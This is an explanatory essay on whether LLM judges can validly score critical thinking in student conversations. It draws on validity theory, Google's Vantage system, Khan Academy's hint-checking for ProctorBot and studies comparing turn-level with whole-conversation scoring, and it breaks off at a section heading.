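# Can a language model validly grade critical thinking in a conversation?

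## Critical thinking, LLM judges and what makes a score valid

Automated scoring of critical thinking means using a computer program, now usually a large language model (LLM), to rate the reasoning in what someone wrote or said. An LLM is a program, built from vast amounts of text, that can carry out written instructions. A school or research team can give it a transcript and a scoring guide and get a score in seconds. The practice grew out of automated essay scoring, which researchers have studied for decades, and now covers students' chats with AI tutors, classroom discussions and debates.

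Suppose Lena, a fifteen-year-old preparing a class talk on school start times, asks a chatbot whether starting later helps. The chatbot says it raises grades and cites one school where marks went up the year the first bell moved from 7:30 to 8:30. Lena asks, "Did anything else change at that school that year?" The chatbot says the school also had two new maths teachers and adds that a single school is weak evidence. Lena concludes that a later start probably helps a bit but that this school's results can't prove it. A second LLM, set up as a grader, reads the exchange and gives a score of 3 out of 4 for critical thinking.

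On the narrowest reading, Lena's 3 means that her two replies fit the scoring guide's description of level 3. Her teacher might also conclude that Lena is fairly good at weighing evidence, on other days and other topics too, that she questions claims by habit, or that she can skip the unit on sources. These conclusions are very different, but they are all based on the same two replies.

### Two definitions of critical thinking

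In December 1987, a committee of the American Philosophical Association commissioned an inquiry into what experts meant by critical thinking. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990), usually known as the Delphi report after the method used, reported the results. Over six rounds, 46 specialists, about half of them philosophers, answered questions and responded to one another's answers. The project director circulated the answers without names so that nobody's standing would influence the others. The specialists agreed to define critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, as well as an explanation of the grounds for the judgment. The sixth skill on their list is self-regulation, which means applying the other five to one's own thinking.

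Of the six skills, more than 95% of the panel counted analysis, evaluation and inference as central, against about 87% for the other three. One assessment specialist objected that interpretation belongs to communication, and that analysis, as the panel defined it, overlaps with reading and listening. This matters when a machine grades a chat, because a student who reads closely and writes fluently will tend to do better on both skills, however good or bad her reasoning is. Another specialist pointed out that standard paper-and-pencil tests can hardly measure self-regulation. Conversation may be better for this, since the transcript shows when a student takes back a claim.

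Thirty years later, Pasquinelli, Farina and colleagues (2020), in *Defining and educating critical thinking*, judged the existing definitions too broad and vague to build teaching or tests on. They proposed a narrower definition of critical thinking as the capabilities that let a person assess the epistemic quality of the information available for a decision (roughly, how far it deserves belief) and calibrate their confidence to match. Lena assesses the information when she asks about other changes at the school, and she calibrates her confidence when she says "probably helps a bit". If she had asked the same question and then announced that start times make no difference, she would have made the assessment but failed to calibrate her confidence. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2026), chose this definition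 for their work on machine scoring because it is specific enough to turn into a procedure.

The two definitions are compatible. Critical thinking is judging the quality of information and arguments and matching one's conclusions and confidence to that judgement, and the Delphi skills are a reasonable guide to where to look for it. In testing terms, critical thinking is a construct, the quality a score is meant to measure. It differs from arguing impressively, and Pasquinelli and colleagues warn teachers not to suggest that what counts in a debate is presenting one's arguments well.

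### Whose thinking, and how much of it

A person can be able to think critically without being inclined to do so. As the Center for Assessment (2021) points out, someone may have the skill to judge whether information is true and not use it. The Delphi panel never agreed on whether the term "critical thinking" covers the inclination as well as the skill. About 61% held that dispositions such as open-mindedness and willingness to reconsider are part of its meaning, while 30% reserved the term for the skills. In the minority's view, a sophist who reasons expertly to deceive is still a critical thinker, though not a good one.

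Some evidence suggests that the distinction between skills and dispositions matters in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* describes a study in which almost 8,000 American post-secondary students took both a critical thinking skills test and an inventory of dispositions. The two sets of scores had a statistically significant but weak correlation. It may be weak partly because the inventory asks people to agree or disagree with 75 statements, and people judge their own open-mindedness poorly. A more direct method would be to put people in situations that call for a disposition and observe what they do. The philosopher Robert Ennis reported promising early work on this method in 1996, but it does not seem to have led to a standardised test. Standardised tests do exist for single dispositions. The Critical Problem Solving Scale, for example, measures willingness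 to suspend judgement by counting the good points that people find in whichever of their own options they consider worst.

A chat like Lena's can also provide evidence of a disposition to think critically, since she questioned the claim without being told to. If she had let it pass, that would have been much weaker evidence that she lacked the disposition. Thinking critically on a given occasion takes both willingness and ability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* explains, and her teacher could not have known from the transcript alone which was missing. She might also have had both but been in a hurry, or the chatbot might have given her a well-supported claim that called for no objection. A teacher can learn almost nothing about a student from a low score on a conversation that contained nothing to object to.

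The score also describes one performance, while teachers mostly want to know about the person. Facione noted that people think more critically in some parts of their lives than in others. Grading one transcript once falls far short of the panel's advice to gather evidence in many situations and by several methods, then cross-check the results.

A conversation, unlike most essays, includes someone else's words alongside the student's. In Lena's chat, the chatbot pointed out that one school is thin evidence, and she used the point in her conclusion. A grader told to rate "the critical thinking in this conversation" could easily credit her with it. A grader could also underrate a capable student whose tutor lectures, because the student has little room to show her reasoning. A tutor that keeps asking "what else could explain this?" draws reasoning out of students who would not have volunteered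 it. To rate the student, the judge has to separate her contribution from the tutor's. If the aim is instead to rate the tutor or the whole discussion, the scoring guide needs to specify that, because it is a different construct.

Scholars have long disputed whether critical thinking is one general skill. The philosopher John McPeck argued in 1981 that general thinking skills do not exist, because thinking is always about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the strongest form of this thesis has obvious counterexamples. For instance, anyone who can spot a confusion between necessary and sufficient conditions can spot it in any subject. It is harder to dismiss the weaker, empirical claim that a person who reasons well in one field will not necessarily do so in another. The cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham argues along similar lines in *How Can Educators Teach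 Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020) that schools should set critical thinking goals within each subject, since training in one carries over to others modestly or not at all. The Delphi panel took a position in between: the skills transcend subjects, but using them well often requires subject knowledge. Peczuh and colleagues still list the question as open.

All sides accept that critical thinking requires background knowledge. Lena knows from experience that a school changes in many ways from one year to the next. She might have had no questions about a claim in organic chemistry, so her score of 3 on school timetables is weak evidence of how she would handle such a claim.

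### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, label or compare texts against stated criteria. The criteria usually come as a rubric, a scoring guide that names the dimensions to rate and describes each level. Developers can give the model the rubric alone, add a few texts that humans have already scored, or train the model further on a large set of such texts. Peczuh and colleagues tried all three on school essays.

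Judges come in three forms. The simplest reads one text and scores it, as Lena's grader did. Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) used this form in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*. They asked six language models to rate students' written counterarguments from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including logic, style and references.

A comparative judge reads two texts and picks the better one. It might read Lena's chat and a classmate's and decide which student reasoned better. Many people find this easier than placing a single text on a scale, and it may be easier for a model too. But the result is only a ranking, so one student will come out ahead even if both reasoned badly.

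In the third form, the judge labels individual turns. It might label Lena's first reply "asks about an alternative cause" and her second "qualifies a conclusion". A separate rule then converts the labels into a score. A teacher can check each label against the message it belongs to, but the labels may miss good reasoning that develops over several messages.

These forms support different conclusions. A comparative verdict cannot show that Lena has reached a particular standard. A tally of labels shows that certain moves occurred, but not whether they were apt. Asking about other changes at the school was a good move because the evidence was a before-and-after comparison at one school. The same question about a large randomised trial would have added little, yet a judge that labels questions only by their form would give both the same label.

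### Reliability and validity

If a person steps on a bathroom scale five times in a minute and reads the same weight each time, the scale is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. A scale that always reads three kilograms too low is still reliable, even though its readings are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a test can be consistent across its different versions, across its items, across occasions and across raters. For an LLM judge, consistency across repeated runs also matters, since the same model can give Lena's chat a 3 in the morning and a 2 in the afternoon.

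It is reasonable to expect consistency across items only if the test measures a single quality, and critical thinking is probably not one. A student can be very willing to inquire but rather closed-minded about the answers. If a judge's scores for evaluation, inference and self-regulation always rise and fall together, the judge may have formed one overall impression and based every score on it.

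Validity is harder to define. Loosely, a valid instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. The American professional standards for testing, in the 2014 edition cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose. Under that definition, no test is valid in itself. The scale that reads three kilograms low is unsuitable for calculating a drug dose by body weight, but it can show whether someone has lost weight since January. Similarly, a judge that is uniformly too harsh might be suitable for comparing two classes but not for deciding whether Lena passes. We therefore can't say whether an LLM judge is valid until we specify what we want to conclude from its scores.

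### From transcript to decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view of validity into a procedure. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) describe its two steps in *The interpretation-use argument*: first state every claim that the proposed interpretation and use of a score depends on, then gather evidence on whether those claims hold. They complain that people in their own field, the education of health professionals, skip the first step and report whatever evidence is at hand. Kane described the result of an unclear argument as "potential for mischief".

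Kane typically names four inferences. Scoring goes from the performance to a score, generalisation from that score to performance on similar tasks, extrapolation from test conditions to real life, and utilisation from there to a decision. The 2016 primer *Validation of educational assessments* stresses that each is an assumption that may be unjustified. Kane offered the four as examples rather than a checklist, and for a graded conversation, generalisation and extrapolation can conveniently be combined into one.

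**From transcript to score.** The claim is that 3 is the correct score under the rubric for what Lena wrote. This claim fails if the judge credits her with the chatbot's remark about thin evidence, if the length or polish of her messages affects the score, or if another run gives a different score. In a classroom discussion, errors can also occur before scoring, when speech recognition garbles a sentence or assigns it to the wrong child.

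**From score to skill.** The claim here is that Lena scored 3 because she is fairly good at critical thinking and would show it elsewhere. Kane thought it was a mistake to simply assume that an underlying trait explains the behaviour a test observes, and Raymond and colleagues describe how language testers now collect separate evidence on this point. Lena might have scored 3 because she copied her question from a worksheet, or because she knows a lot about schools. The rubric might also describe something other than critical thinking.

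The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) names two main ways that last failure can happen. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test misses important parts of the construct. Peczuh and colleagues started from a framework of four skills and dropped one, information seeking, because they were scoring finished essays. That was sensible, but their scores cannot support conclusions about how students look for evidence, which is a good part of what Lena was doing. The other is construct irrelevance, where the test also measures things it should not. The six dimensions that Adewumi and colleagues gave their judges include academic style and credible references, and the instruction for "valid content" mentions a minimum of 300 words. They reasonably single out logic as the dimension tied to critical thinking. A total across all six would reward length and citations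 as well as reasoning. Adewumi and colleagues also concede that a clearly written opposing view does not prove that its writer engaged with the issue.

Good evidence for this second link exists, but collecting it takes a lot of work. In the 1980s Stephen Norris and Ruth King developed a multiple-choice test of one narrow skill, deciding which of two observation reports is more believable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they interviewed about 100 students about the thinking behind their answers, then revised the questions several times until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong answers from poor thinking. The nearest equivalent for an LLM judge is to change the reasoning in a transcript while keeping the wording as similar as possible, and check whether the score changes.

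**From skill to decision.** Deciding what to do about Lena's skill requires further assumptions, even if the estimate of it is sound. Letting everyone with a 3 skip the unit on sources assumes that the line between 2 and 3 is in the right place, that students above it can manage without the unit, and that the policy itself does no harm. For example, students who find out that the grader rewards challenges may start asking "Did anything else change that year?" about every claim, including those they have no reason to doubt.

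Not everyone counts this last link as part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what its users think and whether they should use it in a given way. He may be right about the terminology, but a school that acts on the score needs an answer to both questions, whichever terms it uses.

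Developers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, using a statistic that allows for chance agreement. If two teachers read Lena's chat and each gave it a 3, their agreement with the judge is evidence for the first link, that the judge applies the rubric much as trained people do. This evidence is weaker if the teachers and the judge share a fault, such as overrating confident prose. Their agreement also provides almost no evidence for the other two links. The teachers read the same single transcript, so they have no more information than the judge about how Lena would handle a claim in chemistry, or whether she would be better off skipping the unit.

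Agreement between a judge and human raters can be stronger evidence of validity when other research has already shown that the human ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that checking one measure against another is only as informative as the case for treating the second as a standard. If earlier work had shown that teachers' ratings of such chats predict how students weigh evidence months later, that work would also lend some support to a judge that closely matched the teachers. The support would be only partial, because a judge can match teachers well on average across a class and still misgrade one group of students, such as those writing in a second language.

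## How a conversation is turned into a score

Lena's grader read two replies and picked a level. A system built for schools also has to get the student to show her reasoning, decide whether she has shown enough of it to judge, rate her messages one by one or the conversation as a whole, and combine the results into a score. The choices made at each step change the score, and the teacher who receives it sees few of them.

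Vantage, a Google Research system, uses all of these steps, and Google has described them in enough detail to follow. High school and college students have been able to sign up for it as an experiment since April 2026. A student works on a task with AI teammates in a chat window, and another model then scores the transcript for collaboration, creativity or critical thinking. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and tests it. Its tests of these conversations with real people cover only collaboration, in particular resolving conflicts and managing a project. The figures therefore show how well the system works for those skills, and critical thinking may be easier or harder to assess.

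### Getting the student to show her reasoning

An ordinary conversation may never call for the skill being tested. If a group gets along, nobody can see how its members handle conflict, and a student whose chatbot makes only sound claims has nothing to challenge. Waiting for these situations to arise would take too long, so test designers create them.

Conversation-based assessments used to be scripted. Researchers at ETS, an American testing organisation, built a task in which middle-school students set the alert level for a volcano together with two artificial characters, a professor and a fellow student called Art. The professor asks whether the student agrees with Art, and why. One student answered, "Because art is a computer and knows everything", which clearly shows how that student judges a source. Experts had mapped the possible paths through the conversation in advance and tied each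 move to the skill it should reveal. This made responses simple to score, but the conversations were expensive to write.

*Complex Conversations* (Forsyth, Zapata-Rivera and colleagues, 2024) compared ten of these scripted conversations with ten in which Microsoft's Copilot, an LLM chatbot, discussed volcano alerts with simulated students. Copilot could do things the script could not, such as giving a hint that compared the earthquakes before an eruption to a drumroll getting faster. But an open-ended conversation has no predefined map to score it by, and Forsyth and colleagues still needed a method for scoring the Copilot conversations.

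Vantage keeps the conversation open-ended but steers it. A single model, which Google calls the Executive LLM, writes the lines of all the AI teammates. It has the scoring rubric and instructions to create situations in which the participant can show the skill being assessed. If the skill is conflict resolution, it may have a teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the participant deals with it in some way. In one excerpt, a group is debating whether the government should regulate social media content, and the participant has just recalled who is on which side. The model's private notes mention the need to test whether the participant can propose a way past the disagreement. It then has a teammate called Leo ask how the group should decide.

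To test the steering, Google recruited 188 Americans aged 18 to 25, all native English speakers. Each held two half-hour conversations with three AI teammates, either planning an experiment on paper towels or preparing a debate. Technical problems made three conversations unusable, leaving 373. In some of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the teammates, steered the conversation towards conflict resolution, and in others towards project management. In the rest, each teammate was a separate model and nothing coordinated them. When the conversation was steered towards the skill being scored, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution, and 92.4% contained enough to score project management. Both rates were significantly higher than without steering. Telling participants to pay attention to the skill made no detectable difference.

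Those percentages come from the scoring model rather than from human raters, although Globerson and colleagues report that the human ratings gave qualitatively similar results. They also measure only the amount of evidence, and a test needs more than that. Globerson and colleagues compare the Executive LLM to a computerised adaptive test, which picks harder or easier questions depending on how the test-taker is doing. Such a test can compare people who answered different questions because earlier test-takers' answers have shown how hard each question is. Nobody knows how hard Leo's improvised question was, so two participants with the same score may have faced different challenges. It is also unclear whether people treat AI teammates as they would treat human ones. Elidan and Haramaty (2026) name the transfer to real interactions as a question for further research in *Towards developing future-ready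 skills with generative AI*, Google's announcement of Vantage.

To test critical thinking, Vantage relies more on flawed material than on provocation. The participant plays a newspaper editor who must decide whether to publish an article. One draft is about a study of coffee drinking and cholesterol. The journalist treats an association as proof that coffee raises cholesterol, then jumps to a claim about heart failure and demands that health officials act. The participant can question the journalist and ask an AI research assistant to check facts.

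This is a good way to make sure there is something to object to. However, the editor is told to audit the article for flaws, so finding one is evidence of skill but, unlike Lena's unprompted question, only weak evidence of an inclination to think critically.

The rubric also measures something somewhat different from critical thinking. Four of its six dimensions cover clarifying what a text means, outlining its argument, assessing its information and assessing its reasoning. The other two cover how well the participant uses the AI assistant. An editor who sees without help that the step from cholesterol to heart failure needs more support has thought critically, but has given no evidence, or perhaps poor evidence, on those two dimensions. No dimension is devoted to whether the editor's confidence fits the evidence, which is half of the definition Pasquinelli and colleagues proposed.

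### When the partner gives the answer away

A conversation partner that tries hard to draw out a student's reasoning can end up doing the reasoning for her. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that runs online lessons, had this difficulty in maths assessments where students solve a problem and then explain their thinking to a chatbot called ProctorBot. *Beyond the Hint* (Burleigh, Han and DiCerbo, 2025) defines an inappropriate hint as a reply that reveals a concept the student is supposed to demonstrate. Suppose a student solves 1.5x = 3 by dividing, and the assessor wants to know whether she understands inverse operations. If ProctorBot asks, "How does dividing undo the multiplication?", it tells her that division undoes multiplication. That would be good teaching in a lesson, but in an assessment it means her answer no longer shows whether she already knew this.

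As a remedy, Burleigh and colleagues tested a second step in which a model checks each draft reply against the assessment criteria and rewrites it if it contains an inappropriate hint. From simulated conversations in which a model playing the student kept asking for help or refusing to answer, they picked out 179 points where ProctorBot was prone to hint. The check reduced the share of replies at those points that contained an inappropriate hint from 65.9% to 6.1%.

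Burleigh and colleagues then tested the check on real conversations from high school pilots in spring 2025. Of 350 original ProctorBot replies, 27.4% contained an inappropriate hint. The check reduced this to 20.9% when GPT-4o performed it, 9.4% with GPT-4.1 and 6.9% with GPT-5-mini. They deliberately oversampled replies that looked like hints, so they think the rate in ordinary use is much lower.

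The best result may also look slightly better than it should, because in the real-data experiment GPT-5-mini both rewrote the replies and made the final judgement on whether they were clean. People find this judgement hard too. Three experts labelled 120 of the simulated replies and at first agreed unanimously on only 53. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.19. It rose to 0.88 after they discussed the disputed cases.

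The line is probably even harder to draw in critical thinking. An assessor can write down a concept like "inverse operations" and make sure hints don't reveal it. But almost any good question about another explanation can prompt the student to look for one, which is the skill being tested. If a chatbot asks Lena, "What else could have raised the marks?", it has taken the most important step for her, while "What do you make of that?" leaves that step to her. The chatbot's remark about weak evidence in her actual chat would have been an inappropriate hint if ProctorBot had made it.

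Vantage runs the same risk, since the Executive LLM is given the rubric and steers the conversation to elicit the behaviour it describes. To reach the top level for identifying conflict, a participant has to raise possible disagreements before they break out. Someone who acknowledges a conflict only when prompted gets a 2. When Leo announces that the group can't keep going back and forth, he gives the participant an excellent opening to propose a strategy but removes the chance to point out the deadlock. Globerson and colleagues count how often steering produces evidence, but not how often it prompts the participant with the behaviour being scored. A high evidence rate could therefore consist partly of replies that the teammates had largely supplied.

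### Deciding whether there is enough to score

Vantage uses Gemini 3.0 as its judge. For each message from the participant, Gemini 3.0 receives the conversation and returns a level from 1 to 4 on each dimension of the rubric, or "NA" if the message contains no evidence on that dimension. Without the "NA" option, a judge may give a low score even when the student had nothing to object to.

Since a model's answers vary from run to run, Gemini rates every message 20 times. If any rating is NA, the message counts as NA. Otherwise, its score is the most common level.

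Because all 20 runs must return a level, the system can often discard a message even if Gemini rarely returns NA (no evidence) for it. If Gemini returns NA for a particular message 5% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 return a level is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the system will discard the message almost two times out of three. Even at an NA rate of 1%, it will discard the message 18% of the time. The messages that remain are those with obvious evidence. This keeps small talk out of the score, but it could easily exclude a terse remark like "only one school though" as well, and students who spell out every step would gain an advantage over students who don't.

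Taking the most common level also discards information. A message graded 3 eleven times and 2 nine times gets the same final 3 as a message graded 3 all twenty times, even though the first message's grades were almost evenly split.

Vantage separately decides whether the conversation as a whole contains enough evidence to score. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that converts the message labels into the probability that a human rater would have found too little evidence for any score. The human raters could also decline to give a score, so the system can learn from them when to withhold one.

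In critical thinking, though, a lack of evidence can itself indicate weak skill. An editor who chats with the journalist and approves the coffee article without questioning it has missed its flaws, and the rubric places failure to identify obvious logical flaws at level 1. But no particular message contains that failure. A model that grades the conversation message by message may therefore return NA every time, leaving the weakest performance without a score.

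It is unknown how well Vantage handles such cases, because Globerson and colleagues tested its critical thinking tasks only with simulated students played by Gemini. In those tests, steering again raised the share of conversations with enough evidence to score. Google was still collecting human ratings for critical thinking when they wrote the paper.

They also used a different NA rule for critical thinking. Gemini gave each conversation a minimum and a maximum score on each dimension, and the conversation counted as NA unless the two were the same. This rule measures the judge's certainty, which can be low even when there is plenty of evidence. For example, if a student reasons well about sources and badly about causes in a long conversation, Gemini could give a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 3, and the conversation would count as NA. The evidence rates for critical thinking are therefore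 not comparable with the 85% and 92.4% for collaboration.

Simulated participants are useful for finding faults in a design before real students use it, but they are poor evidence that the design measures a human skill. In another test, Globerson and colleagues told Gemini to behave like a student at a given level of conflict resolution or project management, ran each level 100 times and checked whether the scoring model recovered it. Steering made the recovered levels more accurate overall. But the same rubric defined how the simulated student should behave, what the Executive LLM should look for and what the scoring model should reward, so success shows that these parts are consistent with each other. A real fifteen-year-old at level 2 may not behave much like the description of level 2, and Globerson and colleagues call their simulated conversations "a bit too ideal".

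### Transcript or recording

Whether a rater finds enough evidence also depends on what the rater can observe. An LLM judge usually works from a transcript, while a teacher may have been in the room or watched a recording. A teacher can tell from a hesitation before "I suppose so" that a student is not convinced, but transcripts rarely record such hesitations.

The April 2026 conference paper *Using Multivariate G-Theory to Examine Rater and Source Effects* tested how much this matters. Students in Colombia and Switzerland read documents of varying trustworthiness about migration and wrote a policy recommendation while thinking aloud. One human rater worked from video, while another human and an AI worked from transcripts. They rated six facets of critical thinking, including trustworthiness, relevance and consequences.

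The researchers used generalizability theory, a statistical method that splits the variation in scores into parts due to the students, the raters and the combination of the two. The resulting dependability coefficient measures how far the scores reflect the students rather than the raters. When the human and the AI both used transcripts, dependability was 0.84 in Colombia and 0.90 in Switzerland. When the human used video and the AI used transcripts, it fell to 0.23 in Colombia and 0.59 in Switzerland. Mixing the sources also produced correlations outside the possible range and negative relationships between facets that should be positively related.

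The differences are large, but the study had only 17 participants, ten in Colombia and seven in Switzerland. With so few people, such estimates can vary widely, and impossible correlations are a typical sign of this. Because only one human rated each source, differences between the video and transcript ratings could also reflect differences between the two raters. The AI rater was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It does not follow a written rubric as a prompted LLM does, so its results don't carry over directly to judges like Gemini or GPT-5. The students were also talking to themselves rather than to a partner.

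Raters who used transcripts found more evidence of critical thinking on every facet. Text may give raters richer access to students' reasoning, as the researchers suggest, or these raters may have been more generous. The study's design doesn't let us tell which of the extra findings were right.

Human raters and LLM judges who are supposed to be rating the same thing should be given the same material, but researchers don't always do this. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), which deals with how medical staff talk to patients, some of the human raters had played the patient in the conversation and others had watched it on video, while the LLM judges got an automatic transcript. One of the three skills rated was empathy, which tone of voice can convey or undermine. If a judge and a human disagree about empathy, the judge may have misread the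 words, or the human may have heard something that the transcript lacks.

### One message at a time or the whole conversation

A judge can score each message, as Gemini does in Vantage, or read the whole conversation once and give it a single score. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to university students' chats with AI tools, mostly in science and computing courses. The study is about how students use these tools, and its measure closest to critical thinking is learning orientation. This runs from pure answer-seeking ("just give me the formula") to exploration, such as asking why a mechanism works or what would happen if something changed.

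One of the researchers rated all 248 conversations in the comparison, and another rated 100 of them as a check. GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini then scored the same conversations in both ways. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the model and the humans rank the conversations in the same order, and an exact match means both put a conversation in the same category or at the same level.

| Quality scored by Kobler and colleagues | Model | Correlation, by turn | Correlation, whole | Exact match, by turn | Exact match, whole |
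|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning orientation | GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 72% | 19% |
| Learning orientation | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.33 | 66% | 16% |
| Conversational engagement | GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% | 34% |
| Conversational engagement | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.21 | 50% | 10% |
| Resistance to guidance | GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 63% | 47% |
| Resistance to guidance | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.25 | 56% | 39% |

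Scoring by turn did better in every comparison, and for GPT-5 the gap is widest on learning orientation. There, its whole-conversation scores matched the human raters' only 19% of the time. Choosing at random among the raters' three categories (answer-seeking, mixed and exploratory) would have matched about a third of the time. GPT-5's whole-conversation scores still correlated with the raters' at 0.47, so it detected some of the right differences even though it put most conversations in the wrong category.

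The prompts suggest why. For turn-level scoring, the model sees one student message and the AI reply before it, labels the message exploratory or solution-seeking, and rates its confidence. The score is the share of messages labeled exploratory, with confident labels counting for more. For whole-conversation scoring, the model has to divide the conversation into topics, label each one, and count the topics of each kind. The score is the share of topics labeled exploratory.

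Scoring by turn and scoring by topic can give different results. Suppose a student sends eight messages demanding the answer to one homework problem, then asks why an enzyme slows down in the cold and follows up once. With equal confidence throughout, scoring by turn gives 0.2, because two of the ten messages are exploratory. Scoring by topic gives 0.5, because the eight demands count as one topic and the two enzyme messages count as another. A human reader would probably call the conversation answer-seeking.

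The results support the view that giving a model one small, well-defined judgement at a time, and leaving the arithmetic to a program, can work much better than asking it to tally a whole conversation. They don't show that a model judges worse when it reads more, because Kobler and colleagues changed the amount of text and the unit of counting together, and their whole-conversation method also asked the model to divide, label and count in one go. None of their whole-conversation prompts asked only for a rating on the scale that the humans had used, and a model prompted that way might have done better.

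The human raters belonged to the team that had defined the measures, so the close match shows that GPT-5 can apply that team's idea of learning orientation, which teachers elsewhere may not share. The second rater agreed exactly with the first on learning orientation only 59% of the time.

Kobler and colleagues used an LLM to rate assignment dependency only on whole conversations, and it performed poorly. This measure is meant to capture whether a student is working through set questions, for instance by pasting them into the chat. On a five-point scale, the LLM ratings averaged 3.00 and the human ratings 1.49. The results were worst for a tool that medical science students used to practise past exam questions, where the automated method flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related and human raters flagged 7%.

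Kobler and colleagues explain that LLMs mistake legitimate problem-solving for homework copying. The exam-practice tool may have made this worse, since its messages consist largely of exam questions. The prompt told the model to look for phrases like "Question 1" and verbs like "calculate" as signs that the student was copying. A judge that reads the whole transcript and misattributes the tool's messages to the student will count those questions as evidence of copying. This is the same mistake as crediting Lena with the chatbot's remark about thin evidence, but here it counts against the student.

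A much cruder program that searched the messages for such phrases had a correlation of only 0.35 with the human ratings, barely above GPT-5's 0.31. It matched the human ratings exactly 82% of the time, far more often than GPT-5 did, but a program that always answered "1" would have done about as well, because the human raters had given 81% of the conversations the lowest rating.

Turn-level scoring can miss reasoning that spans several messages, which matters more for critical thinking than for learning orientation because some of the best critical thinking in a conversation is of this kind. Suppose Lena had begun by saying that late starts obviously raise grades, had met some contrary evidence, and had written eight messages later, "I was too sure about that at the start." This is self-regulation, one of the six Delphi skills. A model that is given only that message and the reply before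 it cannot check what she said at the start, whether her view actually changed, or whether the evidence justified the change.

Scoring messages one at a time can also miss bad reasoning. A student may dismiss a study early on because it covers only one school, then later accept a claim she likes based only on her cousin's school. Each message might pass on its own, and a grader would see the double standard only by comparing them. Vantage reduces the problem by giving Gemini the conversation along with each message, but every score still has to be attached to a single message. A sensible design might score each message for the reasoning moves it contains and use a separate question about the whole conversation to assess consistency and changes of mind.

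### From turn scores to one number

Suppose Lena sends six messages and the judge returns NA, 1, NA, 2, 4, NA. Averaging the scored messages gives 2.3, while counting each NA as zero gives 1.2. Her best message and her last scored message both give 4. The average reflects how she typically reasoned, and the best score reflects what she is capable of. The last score reflects where she ended up. That is the fairest summary if she was changing her mind, but a poor one if the chatbot had just given her a hint. Averaging also penalises revision, because a hasty claim still lowers her score after she takes it back.

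Kobler and colleagues combined their labels using fixed weights chosen from teaching experience. Conversational engagement, for example, is 40% length, 25% following up on the AI's answers, 20% referring back to earlier parts of the conversation and 15% acknowledging replies. They took the logarithm of the length, so each additional exchange adds less than the one before. If the longest conversation in the set has 50 exchanges, going from 5 exchanges to 25 still raises the engagement score by about 0.15, as much as acknowledging the AI in every message instead of in none.

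Students can seek answers at great length. This helps to explain why engagement was slightly higher in the course where students had unrestricted access to an AI assistant than with the tools designed to guide learning (0.71 against 0.69), even though far more of the conversations were answer-seeking (92% against 66.5%).

Fixed weights can also give the same score to different behaviour. For resistance to guidance, a student gets 1 point for openly rejecting a hint, 0.5 for working around it and 0 for engaging with it, and the points are averaged over all the hints. A student who works around all four hints therefore scores 0.5, the same as a student who rejects two and engages with the other two. But the weights are visible, so a teacher who disagrees with them can change them.

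Adding up many scores lets random errors partly cancel. Globerson and colleagues saw signs of this in a separate test of creativity, where a Gemini-based judge scored multimedia tasks by 180 students. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.66 on single items scored from 0 to 2, while its total scores for the students correlated with the experts' totals at 0.88. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but totals are usually steadier than the individual scores. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a judge that slightly overrates fluent writing in each message will overrate it in the total too.

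For conversations, Vantage derives its combining rule from human scores. Two raters from New York University scored participants' messages and gave each conversation they rated an overall score from 1 to 4, or NA. Google then fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen to bring the output as close as possible to the human scores. If Gemini's scores are consistently half a level too low, the regression corrects for it. It can also account for human raters caring more about some messages than others, if the inputs reflect the difference.

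Google checked the formula by fitting the weights on all but one conversation, predicting the score of the one left out, and repeating this for every conversation. This guards against a formula that fits only the data used to build it. It may not do so fully, because each participant held two conversations. When one is left out, the other may still be in the data used for fitting, and a person probably performs similarly in both half-hour conversations.

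The two experts agreed only moderately on collaboration (kappas between 0.45 and 0.64), even after several rounds of calibration. The AI scores agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. At least one expert rated about half of the conversations, and both rated half of those, so the comparison between experts covers about 90 conversations. The figures for agreement on numerical scores cover fewer, because they include only cases where both raters gave a number.

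Elidan and Haramaty accurately describe the AI scoring as on par with human experts, but that is a modest standard when the experts often disagree. A regression fitted to their scores reproduces any faults they share. It may also blur their disagreements, since the closest fit to a 2 from one rater and a 4 from another is a 3, which neither gave. Globerson and colleagues do not list the fitted weights, so a teacher checking why a student got a 2 can read excerpts from the conversation but can't see the rule that combined them.

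A rule of this kind is fitted to human scores for the skill, so Google can't fit one for critical thinking until raters have scored enough real conversations on that rubric. Weights learned from conflict resolution would be a poor substitute, because a participant can settle a quarrel with one well-judged message, while an editor who spots only one of the fallacies in the coffee article hasn't done what the task required. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (November 2026), a later paper on Vantage, extends the system from assessing skills to practising them with AI peers and cites the earlier study for the accuracy of the scores.

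## How agreement with human raters is calculated

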